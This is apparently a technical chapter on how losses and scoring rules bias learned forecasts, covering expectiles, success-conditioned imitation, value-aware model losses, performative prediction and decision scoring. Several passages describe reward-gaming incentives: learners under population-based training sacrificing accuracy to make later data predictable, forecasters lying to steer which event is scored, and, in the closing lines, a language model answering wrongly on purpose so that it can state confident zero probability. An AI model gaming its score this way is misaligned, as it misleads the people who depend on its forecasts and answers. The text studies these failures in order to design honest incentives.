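A loss can produce optimistic predictions even when all the recorded data are accurate. The *τ-expectile* of a random quantity is the prediction that minimises the expected squared error when outcomes above the prediction have weight τ and outcomes below it have weight 1 − τ. At τ = 0.5 the weights are equal and the expectile is the mean.

Take a reward of 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. At the best prediction m, the upward and downward pulls balance:

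τ q (1 − m) = (1 − τ)(1 − q) m

so

m = τ q / (τ q + (1 − τ)(1 − q))

For the tins, with q = 0.3, this gives:

| τ | Prediction |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 |

At τ = 0.9, the robot predicts a gain of 0.29 points per attempt but actually loses 0.2. A bonus for predicted success would need a weight of about 3 to have the same effect. The sensor readings are accurate, the forecast doesn't influence them, and the training loss includes no imagined returns. More data would only bring the robot's estimate closer to 0.79. Weighting upward errors more makes the forecast optimistic because the target is a reward; the same loss would make it pessimistic if the target were a cost.

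The formula also shows that, for a yes-or-no outcome, a 0.9-expectile on unaltered data gives the same prediction as ordinary squared error on data in which every success appears nine times. The expectile therefore distorts the forecast in the same way as the success-heavy training batches discussed earlier.

### How Implicit Q-Learning uses expectiles

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) uses this asymmetry on purpose to learn a good policy from a fixed record of someone else's behaviour. The average value of the recorded actions is too low, because the new policy can choose the best of them. Taking the maximum of Q over all possible actions is risky, because Q may be badly wrong for actions that nobody tried. A high expectile of Q over the recorded actions approximates the value of the best one without evaluating any untried action.

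Applying the expectile directly to the TD target would go wrong, because that target varies for two reasons: the agent took different actions, and the environment responded differently to the same action. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that a high target may then reflect only a "lucky" transition. Their method separates the two sources of variation:

1. Fit V(s) to a high expectile of Q(s, a) over the actions recorded in state s.
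2. Fit Q(s, a) to r + γV(s′) with ordinary squared error, which averages over whatever the environment did next.
3. Train a policy to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those whose Q is above V.

Suppose the record contains equal numbers of two grips. A firm grip leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise to a state worth 0. A slow grip always leads to a state worth 0.5. There is no immediate reward and no discount. The 0.9-expectile of the raw targets is 0.79 for the firm grip and 0.5 for the slow one, so the robot would choose the firm grip. With separate losses, Q is 0.3 for the firm grip and 0.5 for the slow one, and V is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.48, close to the value of the better grip.

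Kostrikov and colleagues prove that V approaches the value of the best recorded action as τ approaches 1, and never exceeds it. The proof assumes exact averages. If the record held a single firm grip that happened to succeed, Q for it would be 1 and V would rise to 0.95, so V would reflect luck in a small sample. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives 0.7 as the typical τ, well below the proof's limit of 1. In a test of design choices, *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a high τ cut total return by 16.2%. This is consistent with a high τ favouring lucky outcomes, though lower returns could have other causes.

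### Learning from successes

Many systems learn by imitating what worked. A *Decision Transformer*, for example, trains on recorded episodes to predict the next action from the situation and the return that followed. An operator then specifies a high return and takes the action the model predicts. The training loss can be proper, and the model can correctly estimate which actions usually came before high returns. But, as in the lottery example, assuming success is misleading because the probability of an action given success differs from the probability of success given the action.

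Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a small gambling task to show the problem. There are three actions, and a random policy collects the data. One always pays 1. Another averages −2.5 but pays 1 about half the time. The last never pays exactly 1. Among the recorded episodes that returned 1, two thirds therefore took the safe action and one third took the gamble. A policy that copies those proportions has an average return of

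2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

although the operator asked for 1 and a return of 1 was always available. Unlimited data would not change this figure.

Paster and colleagues tested a Decision Transformer on the gambling task and on two games with random elements. In Connect Four, the opponent failed to put a piece in the rightmost column 20% of the time. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, the reward was 1 for making a 128 tile. The datasets had 100,000, 1 million and 5 million steps. The comparison included *CQL*, which learns values from the same records, and a new method called *ESPER*. These are the best average returns, over three random seeds and with a maximum possible score of 1:

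| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for the Decision Transformer is uncertain, because Paster and colleagues say elsewhere that the model could not exceed 0.2, a win rate of 60%. The gambling result is clearer, and so is a test of dataset size, in which the Decision Transformer did no better with all 5 million steps than with 5% of them.

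ESPER removes luck from the label. It sorts episodes into groups and trains the grouping so that an episode's group does not help a model predict how the environment will respond. It then labels each episode with its group's average return and trains the policy on those labels. In the gambling task, a group could contain every episode in which the agent took the same action, so the gamble's label would be −2.5 even in episodes where it paid 1. Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, asking the policy for an outcome reliably produces it only if knowing that the outcome occurred reveals nothing extra about how the environment responded. The method needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings.

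*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) defends imitating success under narrower conditions. It proves that exact imitation of the actions that led to a yes-or-no success never lowers the success rate. The gambling task is consistent with this. If success means receiving exactly 1, the random policy succeeds half the time and the imitating policy succeeds five times in six. The average return is still negative, because the label doesn't record how large the losses are. Russo warns about this risk when designers use a threshold to turn a numerical return into a success label.

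Even when correctly labelled, a record of successes overstates how well the new policy will do. Conditioning on success selects for both good actions and lucky responses from the environment, and imitation, as Russo puts it, "cannot re-create the luck". Every episode in the filtered gambling data received 1, but the policy trained on those episodes receives 1 only 83% of the time. This gap disappears when the environment is deterministic, as it is when a language model generates text word by word.

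Repeating the process with fresh data also helps. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeated success conditioning converges to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took. In the gambling task, the share of gambles falls from 1/3 after one round to 1/5 after two and 1/9 after three, and the average return rises from −0.17 to 0.30 and then 0.61. Each round collects new gambles, including failures of the kind the previous filter threw away, so an agent restricted to its original record gets only the first round.

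Filtering by success also inflates a world model's forecasts, and weighting by return inflates them less. According to Wei and colleagues, Haghgoo and colleagues multiply each transition's log-likelihood by the return of the whole episode. If successful episodes return 2 and failed ones return 1, the forecast for tins becomes 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7) = 0.46 instead of 0.3. The reweighting of imagined returns described earlier corrects for this bias, but a designer who reused the model without that reweighting would get biased forecasts.

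### Losses that score only what matters for value

A camera image of a bin contains thousands of details that don't affect whether a grasp will succeed. A small model that tries to predict every detail may predict the important ones badly. *Value-aware* losses therefore compare the value of the predicted next state with the value of the real one and ignore every other difference. MuZero, a game-playing agent, popularized this kind of loss.

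Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, asked whether such losses have their minimum at a correct model, a property they call *calibration*. The answer depends on whether the model is deterministic or makes random predictions. Suppose a successful grasp leads to a state worth 1 and a failed one to a state worth 0. The model predicts success with probability p, and training draws one imagined outcome from the model and compares its value with that of the real outcome. The squared difference is 1 when the two disagree and 0 when they agree, so its average is

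p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

With q = 0.3, the true model has a loss of 0.42, while a model that always predicts failure has a loss of 0.30, so training selects the second model. This loss equals 1 minus the average linear score, so it also pushes the forecast to 0 or 1.

Voelcker and colleagues show that, in general, the sampled loss equals the intended one plus the variance of the model's own value predictions. The model can therefore lower its loss by making less varied predictions, even if their average is wrong. This creates a bias towards predictability, whether the predicted outcome is success or failure. Gneiting and Raftery had earlier found the same flaw in a statistical criterion that adds the forecast's variance to its squared error. A forecaster does best on that criterion by reporting a single number, however uncertain they are.

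The model can generate as many imagined outcomes as needed, so the flaw is easy to fix. Voelcker and colleagues draw several, estimate their variance and subtract it from the loss. In the example, the corrected loss is (p − q)² plus a constant, so it is smallest at p = 0.3.

Deterministic models have no variance to reduce, and Voelcker and colleagues prove that under certain continuity conditions they can be sufficient even when the environment is random. The model only has to predict a single state whose value equals the average. For the tins, that would be a state with a value of 0.3, perhaps a tin held loosely, although no real grasp ends that way. The expected return would be correct even though the predicted state never occurs, so the loss can prevent favourable bias without making the model predict what actually happens.

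MuZero's loss also trains the value function, and the correction is not enough for that purpose. Even with a perfect model of the tins, training pairs each imagined outcome with a separate real one, so an imagined success is compared with a real failure 70% of the time. The loss is therefore lowest when gripped and dropped tins both have a value of 0.3. The average is correct, but the robot can no longer tell which state is better. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend the corrected loss for the model and an ordinary TD loss for the values.

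Voelcker and colleagues tested the correction on 1,000 small random environments, using the true rewards and a fixed policy. It made no difference when transitions were nearly deterministic, but gave the lowest error in predicted value when transitions were more random. On seven harder tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, the correction clearly improved returns for the humanoid when the MuZero-style loss trained both the model and the values. It made less difference for the dog, and less when the loss trained only the model. Stochastic models outperformed deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. The researchers suggest that randomness in the model makes its errors harder for the critic to exploit.

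## What if the forecast changes the outcome it is scored on?

Many public forecasts influence the events they predict, contrary to McCarthy's assumption. Researchers call such forecasts *performative*. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a grim economic outlook, which can change what investors do.

### A forecast that raises its own success rate

Return to the robot whose staff tidy the bin around items with high forecasts. Suppose that after a forecast of p, a grasp succeeds with probability

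q = 0.3 + 0.5p

If the forecast is 0, the staff do nothing and 30% of grasps succeed, while if it is 1, they clear the bin and 80% succeed. Solving p = 0.3 + 0.5p gives p = 0.6, the only forecast that is still correct after the staff react to it. Such a forecast is called a *fixed-point prediction*.

The Brier score does not favour it. The expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − 2p) + p²

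and substituting q = 0.3 + 0.5p leaves

0.3 − 0.1p

The loss falls steadily as the forecast rises, so a forecast of 1 scores best. The robot then predicts certain success for grasps that succeed 80% of the time.

Boeken and colleagues split the expected loss into the squared error of the forecast, (p − q)², and the variance of the outcome, q(1 − q). For this bin the pieces are:

| Forecast p | Success rate q | Squared error | Outcome variance | Expected loss |
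|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Moving the forecast from 0.6 to 1 raises the accuracy penalty by 0.04 but lowers the variance by 0.08. When a forecast doesn't influence the outcome, the variance is constant and doesn't affect training, which is why a proper scoring rule normally works.

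The forecast has ended up too high because of predictability bias: the score favours moving the forecast toward whichever certainty, 0 or 1, is closer. The result looks like favourable bias, but the value of a success appears nowhere in the calculation. If the staff get a harder bin, with q = 0.2 + 0.5p, the same score favours a forecast that is too low. The honest forecast is now 0.4, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.1p, and the best-scoring forecast is 0, after which only 20% of grasps succeed.

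The logarithmic score reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. It gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 1 that fails, so the best-scoring forecast for the first bin is about 0.82, which is still higher than the resulting success rate of about 0.71.

### How far the best-scoring forecast can stray

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked whether some other proper rule would avoid the problem. Their analysis uses the convex function G from the previous section, which gives an honest forecaster's average score. When q is fixed, the slope of the expected score is (q − p)G″(p). If q rises with the forecast at a rate q′, the slope becomes

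(q − p) G″(p) + q′ G′(p)

The added term, q′G′(p), pushes the forecast toward values at which honest forecasters score well. For the Brier score, G′(p) = 2p − 1, so when a higher forecast makes the event more likely, this term always pushes the forecast away from one half.

The term for accuracy is zero at a fixed point, so a fixed point between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if the added term is also zero there. That happens if the forecast has no influence at that point, or if the fixed point is where G is lowest, which for the Brier score is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that both cases have probability zero if the response to forecasts is drawn from a sufficiently smooth random distribution. Their theorem covers every twice-differentiable strictly proper rule and any number of outcomes. It does not cover forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, where a self-fulfilling forecast can be both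 true and optimal.

Setting the slope to zero also gives the size of the error:

p − q = q′ × G′(p) / G″(p)

For the Brier score, the right-hand side is q′(p − ½), so the error can't exceed half of q′. If raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the event's probability by one point, q′ is 0.1 and the best-scoring forecast is off by at most 5 points. In the tins example, q′ is 0.5, so the limit is 25 points, and the actual error is 20. The logarithmic score has a lower limit, about 0.22 times q′. In the tins example, the error under that score is 11 points, which reaches the limit.

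In simulations with two outcomes, the worst errors under the Brier score matched the theoretical limit for every q′ up to 0.5. Beyond that, stronger influence reduced the error, because nearly any forecast comes true when outcomes closely follow the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues also generated 1,000 random responses to forecasts over five outcomes, and 948 of the computations finished in time. On average, the best-scoring forecast was a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities, and in a quarter of cases the distance was above 0.138. The random responses gave forecasts a great deal of influence, so these figures are a poor guide to the error in, say, an economic forecast. The error tended to be larger when the honest forecast was far from even odds. It correlated more strongly with where the honest forecast lay (0.41) than with the forecaster's influence (0.31).

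### Two outcomes and more than two

With two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can make the error as small as they like. If G is e^(Kp), its slope is 1/K times its curvature, so the error is q′/K. With K = 50, the best-scoring forecast for the tins is 0.62, and 61% of grasps then succeed.

The drawback of this rule is that its penalty for a small error varies greatly with the forecast. The penalty is proportional to G″, which for K = 50 is about 4,000 times larger at a forecast of 2/3 than at 1/2. A network trained with this rule could learn to forecast well near 2/3 but still forecast poorly near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with a similarly tight limit has the same defect, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

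With three or more outcomes, even this solution is unavailable. Under any proper rule some error remains possible, and the best achievable limit on it shrinks no faster than the forecast's influence does. The solution works for two outcomes because the forecasts lie on a line, where a designer can make G curve as sharply as necessary compared with its slope. Forecasts over three outcomes fill a triangle, and G has contour lines on it along which its value is constant. The penalty for misreporting along a contour depends on how sharply that contour turns, and some stretch of contour always turns gently. A forecaster can misreport along that stretch with little penalty, and gains if doing so moves the true probabilities toward higher values of G.

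A traffic service could face this problem when it forecasts the chances of a jam on road A, a jam on road B, or no jam. Misstating how likely a jam is on A relative to B might send drivers where they cause the least congestion. If that makes "no jam" nearly certain, the service may score better than it would with an honest forecast.

### Conditional forecasts

For some performative questions, no forecast can match the probability that results from making it. Boeken and colleagues imagine policymakers who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above one half. The outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it, so a forecast above one half makes the true probability zero, and any other forecast leaves it at one. This happens because the response changes abruptly at one half. If the response is continuous, there is always at least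 one fixed point, a forecast that matches the probability it produces.

The forecaster can avoid the problem by giving two numbers, 100% without distancing and 0% with it. Both stay correct however the policymakers react. Boeken and colleagues prove a general version for a forecaster who knows only which variables can influence which. That knowledge guarantees a correct forecast if and only if the conditions named in the forecast block every route from the forecast to the outcome.

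An honest forecast may exist and still score badly. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can fail even for conditional forecasts, because the forecast may determine which condition arises and therefore which of its numbers is scored.

They offer a score that removes the outcome's variance. Suppose n grasps follow the same forecast p, and a share s of them succeeds. For any n of at least 2, the quantity

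(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

has an average of exactly (p − q)². For the tins this is (0.5p − 0.3)², which is smallest at p = 0.6. The correction resembles the one that Voelcker and colleagues made to value-aware losses, but it needs several outcomes under the same forecast, so it can't score a one-off event such as an election. It also removes only the reward for a predictable world. A forecaster can still improve the score by moving the world toward the forecast.

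Conditional forecasts are easier to learn from data than to elicit from a forecaster who is trying to maximise a score. Boeken and colleagues show that if the conditions block every route from the forecast to the outcome, and every condition keeps occurring, one round of retraining gives a correct forecast and further rounds leave it unchanged. The result assumes plenty of data and a model flexible enough to fit them.

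### Holding the outcome fixed

Training can also reach the honest forecast with the plain Brier loss, provided the update ignores the forecast's influence. With a stop-gradient around q, the slope of the expected loss with respect to p is 2(p − q). Substituting q = 0.3 + 0.5p afterwards gives

2(p − 0.3 − 0.5p) = p − 0.6

Training raises any forecast below 0.6 and lowers any forecast above it. Without the stop-gradient, the slope is −0.1 everywhere, so training raises the forecast to 1.

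Ordinary training follows this slope on average because it leaves out the data term. Treutlein and Hudson stress that the order of operations matters. Averaging the gradients of the individual losses gives p − 0.6, while taking the gradient of the average loss gives −0.1, because the average loss contains q, which depends on p.

Repeatedly retraining from scratch also converges to 0.6. If a robot starts with a forecast of 1, 80% of its grasps succeed, so it retrains to 0.8. Then 70% succeed and it retrains to 0.7, and after that to 0.65. The distance from 0.6 halves each time because q′ is 0.5. If a forecast is self-defeating and q′ is below −1, full retraining overshoots the fixed point by more each time, but sufficiently small gradient steps that start near the fixed point still converge to it.

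Perdomo and colleagues (2020), whose work Oesterheld and colleagues build on, call a model *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data that its own use produces. A model is *performatively optimal* if it does best once its influence on the data counts too. For a probability forecast under a strictly proper rule, being stable is the same as being a fixed point. Write q(p) for the event's probability after a forecast of p. The proof has two halves:

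- Suppose p* is a fixed point, so that q(p*) = p*. Under a proper rule, no report has a better expected score than the true probability, which here is p*. So p* is stable.
- Suppose p* is stable, so that it is a best report for an event with probability q(p*). A strictly proper rule has only one best report for that event, which is q(p*) itself. So p* = q(p*).

For the tins, the stable forecast is 0.6 and the optimal one is 1. A robot that forecasts 1 and then retrains immediately changes its forecast, because the success rate in the data is 80%.

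Oesterheld and colleagues prove a related result for forecasters that learn round by round. They compare a forecaster's score on the outcomes its own reports produced with the score of someone who knew the probabilities of those outcomes. Under mild conditions, the forecaster's average shortfall goes to zero in the long run exactly when its average forecasting error does.

Splitting the influence among many forecasters has nearly the same effect. When each trader in a prediction market has little weight, their score depends mostly on accuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the market's equilibria then lie close to fixed points. Suppose ten traders forecast the tins, each receives a Brier score, and the staff react to the average forecast. The equilibrium is about 0.61, compared with 1 for a single forecaster.

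### Three honest forecasts for one bank

Honesty does not guarantee a good outcome. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run then becomes

q = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts is exactly right if the newspaper prints it, though depositors would much prefer 0.1.

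The learner's starting forecast determines which one it reaches. If training holds the outcome fixed, forecasts below 0.6 move toward 0.1 and those above 0.6 move toward 0.9. At 0.6, q changes faster than p, so small departures grow. First forecasts of 0.55 and 0.65 would therefore lead to opposite results for the same bank.

A newspaper that chose its forecast to get the best score would not protect the bank either. Under the Brier score, honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected loss, 0.09, because a very likely run is as predictable as a very unlikely one. The lowest expected loss, 0.054, comes from forecasting that a run is certain, which makes the probability of a run 94.6%.

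Treutlein and Hudson still prefer a forecaster with a stop-gradient, because its reports are honest and it does not select among the fixed points to serve a goal. They think it is even safer to ask only about things the forecast cannot influence. In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a way to do this, by having the system predict what would happen if nobody acted on its answer. For the robot, staff could leave a random tenth of the forecasts unread and use only those grasps for training. The forecasts would then be accurate when nobody tidies the bin, but too low for items that staff make easier to grasp after reading them.

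### Learning in one direction

Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency* explains why networks usually don't learn to lower their loss this way in ordinary training. Suppose a network can make a later question much easier by giving a slightly worse answer to an earlier one. Gradient descent weakens the parts of the network that produced the worse answer. When the easy question arrives, it strengthens the parts that answered it, whether or not they helped make it easy. Training therefore favors parts that only take advantage of the easy question over parts that worsen an earlier answer to create it, and the manipulation tends to die out. Reinforcement learning can sustain the manipulation because it gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later.

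Demski presents this as a rough intuition, and it has an exception. If the same parameters happen to both create the easy question and improve the score on it, training may strengthen them. The argument also doesn't rule out a network that has learned to plan and pursues goals of its own.

The timing of the data often determines whether a forecast can change its outcome. A language model in training guesses the next word of a document that someone has already written, so its guess can't change that word. Although both systems update after the outcome is known, the robot's forecast reaches the staff before the grasp and can therefore affect the outcome.

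This protection disappears if someone acts on the forecasts. For example, an investor might secretly watch a model's forecasts of share prices and buy heavily whenever it predicts a fall. The price then often rises instead, so training makes the model stop predicting falls. This happens even though every correction comes from a real price and no gradient passes through the investor. The final forecasts may even be accurate, but they describe a market that the investor's purchases have changed.

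### How selection reopens the channel

A stop-gradient affects only updates that use the gradient it blocks, and trial and error can work without that gradient. Suppose the robot treats its forecast as an action and its Brier score as the reward. It tries forecasts of 0.6 and 1 many times, finds average losses of 0.24 and 0.20, and settles on 1. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that *policy gradients*, which make an output more likely when a high reward follows it, optimise the forecast's full effect in this way. An agent that learns the average score for every possible forecast and picks the one with the best average also settles on 1.

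Selecting among trained models can have the same effect. Suppose a company runs one robot that forecasts 0.6 and another that learns slowly from a high starting point and still forecasts 1. If the company keeps the robot with the lower loss, it will keep the one with the less accurate forecast, even though gradient descent was moving both toward the honest forecast. About 420 grasps by each robot are enough to separate their losses by two standard errors.

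In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the effect of selection with *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The copies include the learners' parameters, so selection can act directly on what a learner predicts.

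In one experiment, a learner predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts above 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step. Learners trained by gradient descent alone almost never made such predictions. Under population-based training they often did, particularly in large populations and when selection was frequent.

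Krueger and colleagues also tested learners that were supposed to maximise only their immediate reward. Cooperating lowered a learner's reward by half a point immediately and raised it by one point at the next step, so a learner that ignored the future should not have cooperated. A simple policy-gradient learner did not cooperate, but adding population-based training made cooperation common.

Q-learning sometimes failed this test even without outer selection. The learner had a discount factor of zero, yet it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. This happened because it usually repeated its last action, so its data mostly contained cooperation after cooperation, which pays 0, and defection after defection, which pays −0.5. Given the same previous action, defecting always pays half a point more, but the learner did not observe the previous action, so it averaged rewards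 across both cases.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that the benefit of one learner's sacrifice went to the next learner in that copy. This *context swapping* reduced the behaviour nearly to its level without selection. With ten learners and selection after every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

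Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service. Recommending an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users shown articles they disliked became less likely to return. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with and without population-based training. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Above 60% accuracy, it produced more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Below 60%, it produced less, perhaps because only a fairly good predictor can exploit its influence. The researchers built the influence on users into the simulation, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about real platforms. The comparison does isolate the effect of the training method, because the performance measure stayed the same.

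### Beliefs that affect their own truth

Philosophers have encountered this problem while asking what makes a belief rational. On one view, accuracy is the basic aim of belief, and the rules of rational belief are good ways to achieve it. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, defend this view against a counterexample by Hilary Greaves.

Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse nearby. Each will come out to play with probability 1 − 0.5x, where x is her degree of belief that the first child is there. If she believes what she sees, x is 1, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, and her lowest expected Brier loss is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she can make herself certain that no child is in front of her, all ten will come out. She is then completely wrong about one child and right about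 ten, for a total loss of 1. Krueger and colleagues gave their learners much the same trade-off with the two random numbers.

Greaves concluded that pursuing accuracy can favor an irrational belief. Konek and Levinstein reply that the example fails to separate a belief from the act of adopting it. An act is good because of what it causes, while a belief is good because it matches the world. They borrow an illustration from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the list, the man has made a mistake, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the detective's record. Adopting the false belief would make Emily more accurate overall, but while she held it she would know that full confidence in all eleven children matched the world better.

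Similarly, Oesterheld and colleagues connect fixed points to a *causal* version of epistemic decision theory that Greaves discusses, in which a believer adjusts a belief until it agrees with what holding it would imply. They connect performatively optimal forecasts to an *evidential* version, which judges each belief by how accurate the believer should expect to be, given that they hold it.

If we judge beliefs by how well they match the world, we can accept a forecast of 0.6 for the tins but not a forecast of 1, because anyone who forecast 1 would know that the success rate was 0.8. For the bank, we can accept 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, and this standard gives us no reason to prefer the forecast under which the bank probably survives.

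## What if the forecaster chooses which event is scored?

People often use forecasts to choose between actions, and then only the forecast for the chosen action can be scored. A company that asks for forecasts about solar and wind power and then invests in solar never learns how wind would have done. The staff who tidied the bin changed the probability of one fixed event, but a forecaster who influences the choice of action also influences which event is scored.

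### Steering toward the predictable action

Suppose a warehouse manager can use grip A, which succeeds with probability 0.5, or grip B, which succeeds with probability 0.1. A forecaster knows both figures and reports a probability for each grip. The manager uses the grip with the higher forecast, sees whether it works, and scores that forecast with the Brier loss.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Grip used | Success rate | Expected Brier loss |
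|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | A | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | B | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The false forecast for A doesn't affect the forecaster's score, because nobody tests it. The forecast for B is exactly right, so an auditor who compared every scored forecast with its outcome would find nothing wrong, even though the warehouse drops nine items in ten. The logarithmic score has the same flaw, with expected losses of 0.69 for A and 0.33 for B.

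A forecaster who can pick the event does best by picking the action with the highest G(p), the average score of an honest forecast. For the Brier score, that is the action whose probability of success is closest to 0 or 1. This incentive is called predictability bias because it favours predictable actions, whether or not they are good ones. If B succeeded 90% of the time, the incentive would favour B, and B would then be the right choice. Even if a scoring rule is proper for each event separately, it does not ensure that the forecaster chooses honestly between events.

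The scoring rule is proper here, and the target is independent because each grip would have worked or failed whatever the forecast. As with the tidied bin, reinforcement learning on the score would reward the lie, but ordinary supervised training would not.

Othman and Sandholm pointed out this problem in 2010. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, illustrate it with a *decision market*, where experts take turns revising a public forecast for each action and earn whatever their revision adds to the score. In their example, a company is choosing whether to invest in solar or wind power. The public forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, and the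 expert earns nothing because the wind forecast didn't change. If the expert also claims that wind can't make a profit, the company invests in solar and the expert expects to earn 2/9. Experts in a decision market can therefore gain by steering the company toward the action whose public forecast is most wrong.

### Sometimes taking the other action

The manager can remove the incentive by giving every action some chance of being chosen and dividing the chosen action's score by that chance. Suppose the manager uses the favoured grip 95% of the time and the other grip 5% of the time. The manager then divides a loss on the favoured grip by 0.95 and a loss on the other by 0.05, which multiplies it by 20. On average the probabilities cancel, so the forecaster's expected loss is the sum of the ordinary expected losses for both grips, as if the manager tested both every time. An honest forecast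 then has an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Forecasting 0.05 for A raises it to 0.54, whichever grip the manager ends up favouring.

Chen and colleagues prove that this works with any strictly proper scoring rule whose scores are finite, as long as every action keeps a positive probability after every possible forecast. They also prove that the randomness is unavoidable if a scheme is to meet two requirements:

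- the expert's true beliefs are the only best report
- the expected score of a report does not depend on how the decision-maker then chooses

In the proof, two experts disagree only about an action that the decision-maker will never take. Any given report has the same expected score for both experts, so the same report is best for both, and it can't match both sets of beliefs. If a single expert's report directly sets the probability of each action, a few reports may rule out an action, but each of them has a report arbitrarily close to it that doesn't. The theorems assume that experts care only about their expected score, not which action the decision-maker takes.

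In the example, random choice lowers the success rate from 50% to 48%. A smaller chance of using B would lower it less but make the score noisier. With a 5% chance, a surprise success with B gives an honest forecaster a penalty of 20 × 0.81 = 16.2, and with a 1% chance the penalty is 81. The promise may also be hard to believe, because the manager sometimes has to use a grip that the forecasts have just shown to be worse.

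### Giving the forecaster a share

Alternatively, the manager can ask for one recommended action with a forecast for it, and always follow the recommendation. The forecaster will recommend the action with the highest G(p), so the manager needs a G that rises with the chance of success. One such function is G(p) = p², which gives the score

2py − p²

where y is the outcome, 1 or 0. Honestly recommending A now earns 0.25 on average, and recommending B earns 0.01.

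*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) interprets scores like this as a sale of shares. A forecaster who reports p buys 2p shares in the project for a total of p², and each share pays 1 if the grasp succeeds. Each share costs more than the one before, so the forecaster stops buying when the price reaches the true probability. If the true probability is 0.5, an honest report earns 0.25 on average. A report of 0.8 buys 1.6 shares for 0.64, but they are worth only 0.8 on average, so it earns 0.16. The shares pay out on the realised return, so they don't reward optimism the way a bonus for imagined return does.

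Apart from some edge cases, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every proper scheme has this form. Here "proper" means that no report has a better expected score than recommending the best action with a true forecast. If m is the reported expected utility of the recommended action and u is the utility that results, the score must be

G(m) + G′(m)(u − m)

where G is convex and its slope, the number of shares, is never negative. If the slope is always positive, recommending a worse action always scores strictly less. The Brier score on its own fails this test, because its slope, 2p − 1, is negative below one half. In effect, the forecaster sells the project short and profits when it fails. The result covers finite sets of actions and outcomes, and a forecaster who cares only about the score.

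The drawback is that shares can reveal only the expected utility of the recommended action. Suppose an intact item is worth 1, a damaged one 0.5 and a dropped one 0, and the true probabilities are 10%, 80% and 10%. A report of 40%, 20% and 40% implies the same expected utility, 0.5, and Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that it must earn the same expected score. Their theorem requires that the expected utility lies strictly between the best and worst possible values, and that the false report doesn't rule out anything that could happen. If the score rewarded the extra detail, a forecaster choosing between two nearly equal actions would have a reason to recommend the more predictable one, even if it was slightly worse. With only two outcomes, the expected utility determines the probabilities, so no information is lost.

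Shares also don't suit every decision-maker. Chen and colleagues prove that when there are at least two actions, a suitable rule exists only if a convex function of the outcome probabilities can represent the decision-maker's preferences. This condition includes anyone who maximises expected value but excludes someone who would rather toss a coin between two actions than take either one.

### Language models that state their confidence

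When a language model gives an answer and a confidence, the score covers the event "this answer is correct". The model influences which event that is, because it produces the answer. It can make the event almost perfectly predictable by answering wrongly on purpose, then state a confidence of zero.

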